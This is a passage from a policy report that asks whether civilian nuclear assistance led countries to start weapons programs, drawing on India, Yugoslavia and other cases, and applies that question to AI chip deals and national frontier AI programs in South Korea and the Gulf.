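If suppliers turned away their most worrying customers, civilian technology would seem safer than it was. Beginning in the 1960s, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, and both refused. Miller looked for the same pattern in power reactors and found attempts to stop Libya and Iran from building them. Only the attempt to stop Libya succeeded. Both countries had already started weapons programs by then, so the refusals can't have hidden many cases in which reactors would have led a country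 to start one.

Miller found little evidence for a related possibility, that countries with power reactors are easier to pressure. These countries traded less, relative to the size of their economies, than countries without reactors, and they were less likely to receive American aid, though they were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally.

Kroenig tried to reduce the problem by matching. For each year in which a country had received sensitive help, he looked for a similar country-year without it, using the characteristics he had controlled for earlier, and compared only the matched cases. The estimated increase in risk grew from eightfold to more than thirteenfold. But matching can only balance what a researcher has measured, and nobody has a yearly measure of how much each leader privately wanted a bomb. Data on incomes and alliances also don't capture France's reasons for helping Israel.

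An experiment would settle the matter, but as Miller notes, researchers (thankfully) can't hand out nuclear programs at random.

Even without selection effects, there would be too few weapons programs to support much confidence. The political scientist Mark Bell (2016) examined 31 variables from the quantitative literature on proliferation, in work that Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, describe and largely endorse. He used three methods:

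- Extreme bounds analysis, which runs each variable through a great many combinations of controls to see whether its apparent effect survives.
- Cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the cases and then tries to predict the rest.
- Random forests, which split the data again and again to find the combinations of factors that best separate the countries that pursued weapons from the ones that didn't.

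No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The published models had little predictive power beyond that of an extremely simple one.

This isn't surprising. If a researcher runs independent tests on 31 variables that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, each at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers had proposed about twice as many explanations as there were weapons programs.

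Bell's result counts against Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's claims, but it doesn't prove their critics right. As Bell himself pointed out, a variable can fail these tests and still matter, because a real effect may be too small to detect or may work through other variables. For the same reason, Miller's finding of no reliable link doesn't prove that energy programs are harmless.

Solingen and Malnight add that most of the models estimate one average effect for all countries and periods, although almost any effect probably depends on circumstances. They consider such averages of little use without interaction terms. Fuhrmann's argument about assistance and threats does at least involve an interaction, but there are few weapons programs, and separating those in threatened countries from the rest leaves even fewer in each group. Solingen and Malnight would rather combine statistics with careful comparisons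 of individual countries, which let a historian trace how a decision was made.

### What premise 1 can safely assert

The evidence supports only a weaker version of Premise 1 than Fuhrmann's. Countries that received civilian nuclear help later started weapons programs more often than seemingly similar countries that hadn't, and the help was probably one of the causes in some cases. The evidence is stronger for help with the fuel cycle than for civilian help in general. It doesn't extend to power programs that depended on foreign fuel, where the added risk of losing the supply may have offset the added skill.

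Nobody can reliably estimate the size of the effect. Selection and a few debatable dates could also explain the whole correlation, and nothing in the data rules this out. I still think a modest effect is likely, mainly because the mechanism is plausible and two different measures of civilian help, Fuhrmann's agreements and the IAEA's fuel-cycle projects, give results in the same direction.

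## How civilian nuclear help fed weapons programs, and how it failed to

A single country's history, if well documented, can sometimes show whether civilian help worked through skills, materials or domestic politics when statistics can't. India is the natural place to start because foreign governments helped it generously, it tested a nuclear device in 1974, and historians have since read much of the correspondence between the people involved.

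### What India had before the help arrived

In March 1944 Homi Bhabha, a Cambridge-trained physicist and nephew of the industrialist Sir Dorabji Tata, asked the Tata family's trust to pay for a school of fundamental physics. The Tata Institute of Fundamental Research opened the next year, two years before Indian independence and eight years before Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. India set up an atomic energy commission under Bhabha in 1948.

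Political interest came just as early. In January 1947 Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be India's first prime minister, told the Indian Science Congress that atomic energy might be used for war or peace, and that India would develop it "to the fullest". *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022) argues that Nehru and Bhabha wanted freedom of action above all, and so chose technology that could serve both civilian and military ends.

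So foreign help didn't give India's leaders the idea of keeping open the option to build a bomb. But in the early 1950s they had very little means of building one. Meghnad Saha, a physicist, member of parliament and Bhabha's chief critic, complained of the commission's "do-nothingness". He said it had monopolized the money for science and technology and had hardly anything to show for it.

### The reactor and the reprocessing plant

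Britain was the first country to give India nuclear help. In late 1954 its atomic energy authority gave India engineering drawings, technical data and enriched uranium fuel for a small research reactor. Indian engineers built the reactor themselves and started it in August 1956. It was the first in Asia outside the Soviet Union.

Canada's contribution was much more important for the bomb. Under an April 1956 agreement, it supplied India with a 40-megawatt research reactor as development aid, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. The reactor, which became known as CIRUS (for Canada, India, reactor and United States), ran on natural uranium and could make a significant amount of plutonium.

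Bhabha needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and in 1959 he bought designs for one from Vitro International, an arm of an American company that had grown out of the wartime bomb project. According to Sarkar, the sale was legal and nobody objected. Indian engineers adapted the designs and finished the plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in February 1964, eight months before China's first nuclear test. The plant was exempt from foreign inspection because they had built it themselves. The US State Department's intelligence bureau reported that India had now paid most of the capital costs of a small weapons program.

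The purchase of those designs makes India a less clear example of ordinary civilian help. Kroenig does not list India among the countries that received sensitive assistance, but plans for a reprocessing plant are close to what he meant by the term. If they count as sensitive, one could fairly say that the Indian bomb needed both kinds of help.

The evidence on materials is direct. India made the plutonium for its 1974 device from fuel from the CIRUS reactor, as the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) records. India's agreement with Canada, which Abraham and Ramana quote, required it to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". By mid-1964 India had replaced the Canadian fuel with its own uranium, and Bhabha held that Canada's controls on the fuel no longer applied.

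The suppliers had warnings. In 1968 Canadian inspectors were alarmed to find that operators had irradiated fuel so lightly that it would yield weapons-grade plutonium. They thought India could produce up to 12 kilograms of it a year, according to Firstpost. Indian officials insisted on their right to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. According to a cable in the State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the United States replied in 1970 that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful.

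Even well-placed observers misjudged what India would do. In March 1972 the head of Canada's nuclear regulator, just back from a visit, told American diplomats there was "no chance" of a test while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and the chairman of India's atomic energy commission remained in office. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Embassy Canada cable 391 to State Department, 'India's Nuclear Intentions'* (1972) records the conversation. Six months later Gandhi authorized work on a device. About 75 scientists and engineers designed and built it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*, and exploded it in May 1974.

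The role of foreign expertise in India's weapons program is almost as clear as the role of foreign materials. The British drawings gave Indian engineers a first reactor to learn on, and the American designs gave them practice in handling plutonium. They could probably have learned the same things without this help, but more slowly. The contribution of formal training under Atoms for Peace is less clear, because Bhabha and several other senior figures had studied at Cambridge or elsewhere abroad long before the program existed.

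### Bhabha's department as a constituency

Foreign help also strengthened Bhabha against his rivals at home. In 1955 he presided over the first UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva, and kept everyone from Saha's institute out of the Indian delegation. Sarkar calls Bhabha's diplomacy there a political victory over Saha, whose students later struggled to find jobs in Bhabha's department.

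Foreign money also let Bhabha get around domestic limits on spending. In the early 1960s India's Planning Commission refused his requests for a larger budget. General Electric bid $101 million to build two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and Bhabha could expect American aid to cover about 70 percent of that.

The department acted most visibly as a pressure group in the weeks after China's nuclear test of 16 October 1964. Eight days after the test, Bhabha said on the radio that a stockpile of 50 atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, or about $21 million. That was under half of what parliament had approved for his department the previous financial year. Members of parliament who wanted a bomb cited the figure against Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri, who was arguing that India couldn't afford one. Shastri had to ask the British government for an independent estimate,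 according to *Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* (2021).

Shastri defeated a motion in favor of nuclear weapons that November, but he made a concession, telling parliament that India should develop nuclear devices as far as possible for peaceful purposes. A foreign civilian program helped here too. The United States was studying nuclear explosions for mining and digging harbors, so India could describe work on an explosive as the same sort of research.

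This is good evidence that a civilian establishment can press for a bomb. Bhabha controlled the technical information, and a prime minister who doubted it had nobody in India who could check it. But China's nuclear test had made people more willing to listen to him, and India had lost a border war to China two years before the test. His budget rose by 76 percent in the first financial year after that war, and fear may have contributed as much to the increase as lobbying did.

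Historians disagree about how much India's leaders feared China's nuclear weapons. *Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* draws on declassified Indian papers to argue that leaders gave fairly little weight to the Chinese nuclear threat between 1964 and 1974. They thought superpower rivalry would protect India, and they worried about the political consequences of building a bomb. By contrast, The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* cites a note from about 1968 by P. N. Haksar, Indira Gandhi's secretary, as evidence of unease about China's tests. It also disputes the historian George Perkovich's view that India's scientists acted without any national security strategy behind them.

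The scientists' own enthusiasm has to explain more of the 1974 test if India's leaders were calm about China than if they were alarmed. But the scientists didn't always get their way. After the test, Haksar, by then chairman of the Planning Commission, refused them the money for another one, and India did not test again until 1998.

American officials wanted to sell India the Tarapur reactors partly to keep it from building a bomb, which bears on the idea that assistance can replace a national program. Ambassador John Kenneth Galbraith argued that when China tested a nuclear weapon, India would need an impressive nuclear achievement of its own to point to. India would have to buy enriched uranium for the reactors from the United States and accept inspections. The two governments signed the agreement in August 1963. In October 1964, a State Department report proposed more "dramatic projects"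 of this sort, with the space program as an obvious candidate.

India accepted power reactors and help with rockets but still built a nuclear device. Offering this help may have delayed the test, though the leaders' own reluctance explains the delay at least as well. The offer failed to prevent the test because India could already make plutonium without inspections, using the CIRUS reactor and the Trombay reprocessing plant, and a new power station did not change that.

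The Indian record strongly supports the materials and expertise mechanisms. It moderately supports the constituency mechanism, though Indians created this constituency and foreigners enlarged it. Foreign help probably brought the 1974 test forward by several years, but there is much less reason to think it created the wish for a bomb.

### Iran, South Africa and North Korea

In Iran, the government that misused the help was an enemy of the one that had received it. American assistance ended with the 1979 revolution, but the research reactor and hot cells remained, and from 1988 the new government used the reactor for covert reprocessing experiments.

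The most expensive project, the large and highly visible power plant at Bushehr, was less useful to a secret program than a small reactor that attracted little attention. West German firms were still building the plant when the Iranian revolution came. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq bombed it in March 1984 and several more times during the Iran-Iraq War.

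Iran offers moderate evidence that equipment and practical experience from civilian help can feed a weapons program. The experiments depended on what the Americans had left behind, but they did not lead to a bomb. The plants that later alarmed other governments most, at Natanz and Qom, enriched uranium, and hot cells do not help with enrichment. Iran offers almost no evidence for the constituency mechanism, because the revolution removed the government that had ordered the program.

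The change of government also makes a simple selection effect less likely. The men who ran the experiments had not signed the agreements with Washington, so their wish for a bomb can't explain why Iran received the help. The shah may have wanted the option of a bomb too, but that would explain only why he sought the equipment, not why his successors found it useful.

Fuhrmann writes that, under civilian agreements, South African scientists trained in the United States and North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union, and that this training eventually helped both countries toward the bomb. He gives no numbers or names in that account, so it is hard to judge how much difference the training made.

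South Africa, a favored customer because it produced uranium and was friendly to the United States, also bought an American research reactor, Safari-I. But it made the material for its bombs in its own enrichment plant, so if American help mattered, it mattered mainly through the people it trained. That is plausible, because experienced nuclear engineers make it easier for a country to build an enrichment plant. To show it, a historian would have to trace particular trainees from American laboratories into the weapons program. Until someone does, these two cases are weak evidence for the expertise mechanism and no evidence for the others.

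### How foreign ties weakened Yugoslavia's program

The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2011) argues in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that sending scientists abroad for training can be a loss for their country rather than a gain. Research on technology transfer to poorer countries has found that recipients often can't absorb what they are given, and that some of their best people leave. He thinks most writers on proliferation assume instead that recipients gain everything they are given.

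Hymans borrows his framework from the economist Albert Hirschman. Someone who is unhappy with an organization can put up with it (loyalty), complain (voice) or leave (exit). Foreign contacts change the cost of each choice for a nuclear scientist:

- Loyalty becomes more expensive. A scientist with an international reputation has to publish to keep it, and nobody can publish secret work on a bomb.
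- Voice becomes safer. A government will hesitate to jail or silence someone with famous friends abroad.
- Exit becomes easier. Foreign laboratories already know what the visitor can do and may offer a job.

Yugoslavia under President Josip Broz Tito looks like a hard test for this argument, because it got so much help. The Soviet Union supplied two research reactors and the United States a third, along with $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norwegian engineers began teaching Yugoslav staff to reprocess fuel in 1962, and in 1966 the staff extracted their first small quantities of plutonium. In 1964 American officials listed Yugoslavia among 11 countries that could make nuclear weapons or soon would be able to.

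Meanwhile the program was losing its leaders. Seven men ran its three main institutes in their first decade. By 1961 six had resigned, four of whom had left the country, and the seventh left in 1964. The program also lost Dragoslav Popović, one of its most promising physicists. He had spent two years in Norway, where he published a measurement of how uranium-235 splits, a subject the nuclear powers had kept secret. He came home, but in 1961 went to Vienna to run the IAEA's inspections.

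Others stayed and resisted. Ivan Supek, who directed the institute in Zagreb, opposed importing the Soviet reactors and tried to shield his staff from weapons work. He lost the directorship in 1958 but kept a seat on the national program's scientific council for four more years. He later said he had used his international fame to make himself hard to remove.

At a meeting in 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, Tito ordered Yugoslavia's scientists to build a bomb. The physicist Ivo Slaus, who was there, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. Less than a month later, Slaus left for a long-planned research visit to the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The revived project made essentially no progress before Tito died in 1980, and the government abandoned it in 1987.

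Hymans blames the program's failure mainly on bad management, and says foreign ties made the damage worse and harder to repair. He expects foreign ties to have this effect mostly in smaller developing countries with badly run programs. India, by contrast, had enough scientists to lose some, and a competent civil service to manage the rest.

Even this limited claim is somewhat too strong. The largest wave of departures came after Yugoslavia opened its borders in about 1965 and halved the nuclear program's budget in 1966. Scientists then had reasons to leave with or without a foreign fellowship. By 1970, 34 percent of the country's most highly qualified metallurgists were working abroad, and Western European companies had recruited them without any help from Atoms for Peace. The 1950s offer better evidence for the claim, because emigration was tightly restricted and a fellowship was one of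 the few ways out. But most of the 440 scientists who trained abroad in that decade came back. Hymans replies that many returned because they couldn't get jobs in the West, which may well be true but is hard to measure.

The historian Marko Miljković gives a very different account in *Tito's Proliferation Puzzle* (2021), based on Yugoslav archives. He finds that Yugoslavia, a poor country that started from almost nothing, had mastered the whole fuel cycle on a small scale by the mid-1960s, from uranium mining to weapons-grade plutonium. It did this by playing the superpowers off against each other. He thinks security concerns were the strongest reason both for starting the program and for giving it up around 1970, when Yugoslavia ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He criticizes Hymans's work on the subject for lacking proper evidence from Yugoslavia.

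The two accounts are partly compatible. A few well-trained people can extract a little plutonium in a laboratory while their organization falls apart, and Hymans also reports the 1966 extraction. The accounts differ over why the program ended. The loss of scientists was secondary if Tito's government gave up the bomb because it felt safer. But his 1974 order suggests he still wanted one, in which case the loss helps explain why he couldn't have it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Former Yugoslavia Nuclear Overview* also mentions unenthusiastic scientists and a lack of money in that later attempt.

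Yugoslavia is therefore moderate evidence that foreign ties can drain a weapons program of talent. It is weaker evidence about the decision to *start* one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* reports that Stevan Dedijer, a former director of the main institute, dated Yugoslavia's decision to seek a weapons capability to the late 1940s. That was before any Atoms for Peace money arrived. The loss of talent also didn't stop Tito from ordering a weapons program again in 1974.

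If Fuhrmann's theory is right, a brain drain should discourage a leader from starting a new program, but only if the leader knows that scientists are leaving. Hymans points out that scientists who leave quietly don't tell their superiors what has gone wrong. Tito seems to have had an outdated idea of what his scientists could do.

### Belgium, which took the help and didn't seek a bomb

Historians of proliferation rarely study countries that took civilian nuclear help and never sought a bomb. Belgium is a useful example because we know why it received help. Its colony in the Congo had supplied uranium to the United States. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the United States had a clear obligation to help Belgium build a power reactor before helping any other country, and that doing so might keep the ore coming. According to Sarkar, the resulting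 reactor at Mol was the first pressurized-water reactor outside the United States.

Civilian nuclear help gave Belgium expertise, equipment and a nuclear industry with an interest in expanding, but Belgium never started a weapons program. As a founding member of NATO, it had American protection, and its nuclear industry could grow by selling electricity.

Belgium suggests a limit on the constituency mechanism. A civilian nuclear establishment will press for growth, but whether it asks for a bomb depends on what else it could ask for and on whether the government feels threatened. Bhabha could point to China's nuclear test, while his Belgian counterparts had nothing comparable. Belgium is only one case, so it can't refute a claim about probabilities, and this explanation rests more on circumstances than on records of what Belgian ministers discussed.

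### What to look for in AI

Each of these mechanisms should leave traces that an outsider could check in a country that receives AI assistance. A trace is better evidence if it appears after the assistance and involves the same people, money or machines. If a ministry budgeted for a national frontier program before it signed its first chip deal, the deal did not create the wish for that program.

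- Expertise: Engineers who learned on a foreign-backed project go on to train a large model from scratch, or to build a large computing cluster without the supplier. Running a foreign model, or making small changes to one, would be much weaker evidence.
- Cheaper materials: A national developer trains its models on chips that arrived under a civilian deal. An earlier sign would be a contract that lets a local company decide what the chips are used for.
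- Constituency: An agency or company that grew because of a deal asks its government to pay for a larger national model. Low cost estimates that no one else in the country can check would be a further sign, as would a budget that escapes the usual scrutiny.
- Loss of talent: People who trained under a deal take jobs with the supplier or with laboratories abroad. The departure of a program's directors would be more telling than the number of students who stay overseas, and so would a national program that has to hire foreigners for its most senior technical jobs.

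## What counts as a national frontier AI program

Premise 3, that AI has an outcome comparable to the bomb, is hard to test because the frontier keeps moving. AI Frontiers argues that even the crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, so a state either has one or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance.

South Korea shows how awkward this is in practice, because the target moved while Korean teams were still building their models. In 2025 the government launched a competition to build a national model with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, and Korean officials acknowledged that the competition had changed. By October they were planning a second, much larger project aimed at the frontier. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law and policy specialist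 at Gachon University, pointed out that the first project had also been meant to produce a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

### A ladder of outcomes

This table puts the things that countries do under the name of sovereign AI in order of difficulty. The time limits are judgment calls.

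| What the country does | Would an attempt count as a national frontier program? |
|---|---|
| Hosts data centers that foreign companies run | No |
| Runs open-weight models and adapts them | No |
| Trains its own national-language model, well behind the leaders | No, though its engineers learn relevant skills |
| Trains a model near the frontier, at most about a year behind the best public model on release | Yes |
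| Trains at the frontier and keeps pace, staying within about three months of the leader from one release to the next | Yes |

Hosting data centers can't count as a national frontier program, because it is one of the forms that AI assistance takes. If a researcher treated a new data center as the outcome, the claim that assistance leads to frontier programs would be true by definition. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries. Of the new projects in the first half of 2026, 80 percent were for infrastructure such as data centers, so a researcher could easily mistake assistance for its outcome.

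Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, a short extra round of training on a smaller dataset. CNAS found that most national model projects that disclose their starting point had fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of those foreign models were American, and Meta's Llama was the most common. A country that fine-tunes a foreign model becomes more skilled at using AI but still relies on a foreign developer for the underlying model.

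Training from scratch is a bigger step, and more governments are paying for it. The number of from-scratch models in the CNAS index has roughly doubled every year, and they now make up about 40 percent of all the model projects. All of them are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. These projects are still a long way from the outcome the seeding claim predicts, but they matter for premise 4 because their engineers practice most of the steps a larger model would require.

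A one-year limit for "near the frontier" is generous. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14, and Chinese companies are widely seen as competing for the frontier. A six-month limit would sort the countries in the CNAS index in much the same way, because none of the models they trained from scratch comes close to the frontier.

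The ladder describes what a country has achieved, but premise 1 is about *pursuing* weapons. The AI equivalent is starting a serious attempt to train a model near the frontier, whether or not it succeeds. A country may therefore already have a national frontier program even if its best model is mediocre, and having an excellent adapted model doesn't mean that a country wants such a program.

### How far the best open-weight models trail

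A country can have the capability of the best open-weight model without training anything. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a composite index of AI tests.

On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

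Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days of its lag are the time that has passed since then. A country that trains one excellent model and then stops will slide down the ladder at the same rate, so the definition of the top rung includes keeping pace. To stay there, a government has to keep paying for new models.

These figures also show that whether a model meets a target like South Korea's can depend on the index used. On Raschka's index, 95 percent of the leader's score would be about 350, which no open-weight model in the world had reached by early December. The same models might easily meet the target on an index with a different zero point.

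The size of the gap between open models and the leaders depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. Measures also disagree about when the gap was smallest. On those 17 benchmarks, open models came closest to the leaders around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release.

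All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, as Raschka notes, so the real gap to the frontier is probably larger. But it is still small enough that a government that trains a model six months behind the leader will have spent a great deal on a model less capable than one it could download for free. The government may have good reasons to do this, but getting a more capable model can't be one of them.

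### A definition, and some hard cases

In this report, a country has a national frontier program once its government commits money, chips or staff to training a model at or near the frontier. This applies only if the country would still have the weights after its foreign partners left, and could train a successor on the chips it already has.

South Korea's new project is the clearest example so far of a national frontier AI program. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that the government planned to invest 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Participating companies must match the investment. The project aims to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, and work should begin in March 2027. The 2027 budget that went before a full session of parliament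 on 2 December included a total of 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to Kim (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*.

South Korea's program is harder to date than to identify. The 2025 competition also aimed close to the frontier at the time, so the program began in 2025 if we judge by ambition, but in 2027 if we judge by when its resources reached a plausible scale. As with nuclear weapons programs, a two-year difference could easily change whether foreign help came before or after the program began.

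Apertus, a Swiss model, passes the test of control and fails the test of ambition. Swiss public institutions, including two universities, trained it from scratch on public supercomputers and released everything, "weights, data, training code", as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it. No foreign company can withdraw it. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models. But Apertus performs well below the frontier, so it belongs with the national-language models. Its openness is no obstacle in itself. Control here means that nobody abroad can take the model away, and a government can have that while giving copies to everyone. (Nobody would say this of a bomb design.)

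Programs are harder to classify when foreign engineers help build them. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, and reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base model. If that is accurate, Kazakhstan would need 01.AI again for the next version, so AlemLLM wouldn't count even if it were much better. NAVER Cloud (2026), part of South Korea's largest internet company, says it designs the underlying technology with Nvidia but trains its HyperCLOVA X model itself, from scratch and on its own data. If so, Naver could continue without Nvidia's help, and that help wouldn't disqualify a national program built around Naver.

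The Korean government applies a stricter rule. In January 2026 it dropped Naver from the national competition. According to Asia Business Daily, Naver had used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, without changing its weights. An encoder turns inputs such as images into numbers that the rest of the model can use. The ministry wanted teams to reset any borrowed weights and retrain them on their own data. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) explains that the models also had to be free of outside licensing restrictions. The rule is sensible for a contest in originality but too strict for the seeding claim, because a team that borrows one component may be able to build a replacement.

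*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control part of what a country needs for AI, from strong sovereignty, in which all of it is domestic. An even stricter definition of a national program could require strong sovereignty, but that would leave almost no programs to study. South Korea intends to spend more than four-fifths of its program's government funding on American chips, and the United States itself depends on chip factories in Taiwan.

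A state company that buys chips and only rents them out doesn't have a frontier program, however many it owns. It would start one if it set aside a large share of those chips to train its own model. A private company's program can also count, because purpose matters more than ownership. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* contrasts the state-owned programs common in the Gulf with South Korea and Japan, where governments back private companies. Both arrangements can count as state-backed. France's Mistral is a borderline case because the president has courted investors for it, which doesn't necessarily mean the state has paid for a training run.

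Rankings of "sovereign" models are a poor substitute for this kind of sorting. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that the Emirati model Falcon H1 came first in an index that scores government ownership, original construction, depth in the local language and mass deployment, but not general capability. The "sovereign" label can also mislead about independence, since K2-Think, another Emirati flagship, began as a version of Qwen.

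### When the civilian product is the prize

Generating electricity doesn't require a bomb, so a country with a civilian nuclear program builds one only if a leader decides to divert people and material toward it. Historians can date that decision, and inspectors can look for the diversion. AI may involve no comparable decision, because the same model can help both a bank and an army write software. A country might train a frontier model purely because it expects to become richer, without diverting anything from civilian use.

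Countries have an economic motive to build their own frontier models. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, mentions plans for national models in Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia. Skeptics usually tell such countries to leave frontier models to the United States and China and to specialize in what they already do well. The taskforce decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The post cautions that this advice resembles the World Bank's outlook before South Korea's steel industry took off. After that growth, the Korean steelmaker POSCO signed a joint venture in 1986 to modernize an American plant in California.

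AI Frontiers argues that if open models that trail the frontier by a few months are good enough for most business uses, and for core military ones such as intelligence and logistics, states will have much less reason to stockpile advanced chips. On this view, countries would use AI widely but rarely train frontier models, so AI assistance would lead to few national frontier programs.

Part of the objection does not apply here, because the seeding claim about AI concerns whether countries become independent of their suppliers. Assessing it requires a distinction between dependent and independent programs, which the definition above provides, but not one between peaceful and military programs. A frontier model that a government trains for economic growth still counts.

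It is harder to tell whether any country wants independence at the frontier for its own sake. A country can cheaply get control by downloading an open model, or the best public capability by subscribing to a foreign one, but getting both in one model is expensive. South Korea plans to spend 4.7 trillion won to match Chinese models whose weights it could download, so it must want something the download doesn't provide.

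Korea's ministry named national security as a reason for the frontier project, and the science minister mentioned cybersecurity threats. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government also put industrial uses of AI on a separate track. In September, the government had already chosen a Naver-led group to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times (2026). So at least one government has separated using AI from controlling a frontier model in its own budget. The distinction is not sharp, because finalists in the older competition can join the frontier project, and a Korea University professor expects companies and public bodies to drop the older national model once a better Korean one exists.

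Downloaded models and subscriptions also serve a government worst in security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in hacking and defense skills than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability. Some of the most useful closed models aren't on general sale. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several that companies released in early 2026 only to selected organizations, including Claude Mythos and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5. Access can also end suddenly. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from offering its two newest models to foreign nationals, and that the company responded by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic began restoring access around the start of July, after the government lifted the controls.

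This is reasonably good evidence that control of a frontier model is a goal in its own right, with uses that a rented or downloaded model can't fully cover. Premise 3 therefore holds loosely. Researchers can define an outcome for AI and observe it, though with some disagreement about dates.

This loose definition weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, though. In Fuhrmann's account, few leaders had much reason to want a bomb unless they faced a threat, which is partly why weapons programs were so rare. Almost every government has some reason to want a frontier model, if only for growth or prestige, and those motives alone could lead one to start a program after it receives chips. AI would fit the nuclear pattern better if threatened countries pursued frontier models while safe countries with similar help and means settled for less capable ones. South Korea and Switzerland fit, but South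 Korea's giant electronics industry may also explain the difference, and two countries are a small sample.

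## What chip and data-center deals give the recipient

Indian engineers learned from the CIRUS reactor and the Trombay reprocessing plant because they ran both themselves. Whether AI assistance builds expertise in a similar way, as premise 4 requires, depends on who runs the chips and what they do with them. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have agreed to buy many American chips, and they have divided the work with American companies differently.

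### Who owns and runs the Gulf's chips

On 23 November 2026 the US government announced that it would let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-run data centers in Qatar. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) These are limits on what the department will authorize, so Qatar may receive far fewer. The department also didn't specify which chips, and newer chips can do much more work than older ones.

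Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones story, reports that the 200,000 chips will go to data centers owned by American companies. Who operates a data center matters more for the recipient's expertise than who owns it, and in the Gulf the owner and the operator are often different companies.

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) compares four Gulf deals by who pays, who owns and who operates. Under a 2024 partnership, Microsoft runs its cloud and AI software inside data centers owned by G42, an Emirati technology company. G42 is also paying for and building Stargate UAE, a campus near Abu Dhabi whose first phase should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Chavez expects OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms to run the AI systems there, while the Emiratis provide land, money and buildings.

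A preliminary agreement in 2025 reportedly allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42's own systems and 400,000 for American companies operating in the country. At that rate, G42 would receive as many chips each year as QAI may receive in about two years.

Those figures probably no longer limit G42, though they still indicate its plans. In July 2026 the US government stopped requiring licenses for AI chips going to the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and several American firms, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Emirati government's access extends to the Ministry of Defense but not to state-owned corporations, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

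The July rule also makes it harder to say what a national company is. Skadden notes that the approval for G42 and Core42 depends on their becoming American companies by April 2027, and Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) reports that G42, the Emirates' flagship AI firm, has a plan to do so. An American G42 would presumably still employ engineers in Abu Dhabi, who would keep whatever they learned. But the Emirates might not control a model that the company trained, and if they didn't, the model wouldn't count toward a national frontier program.

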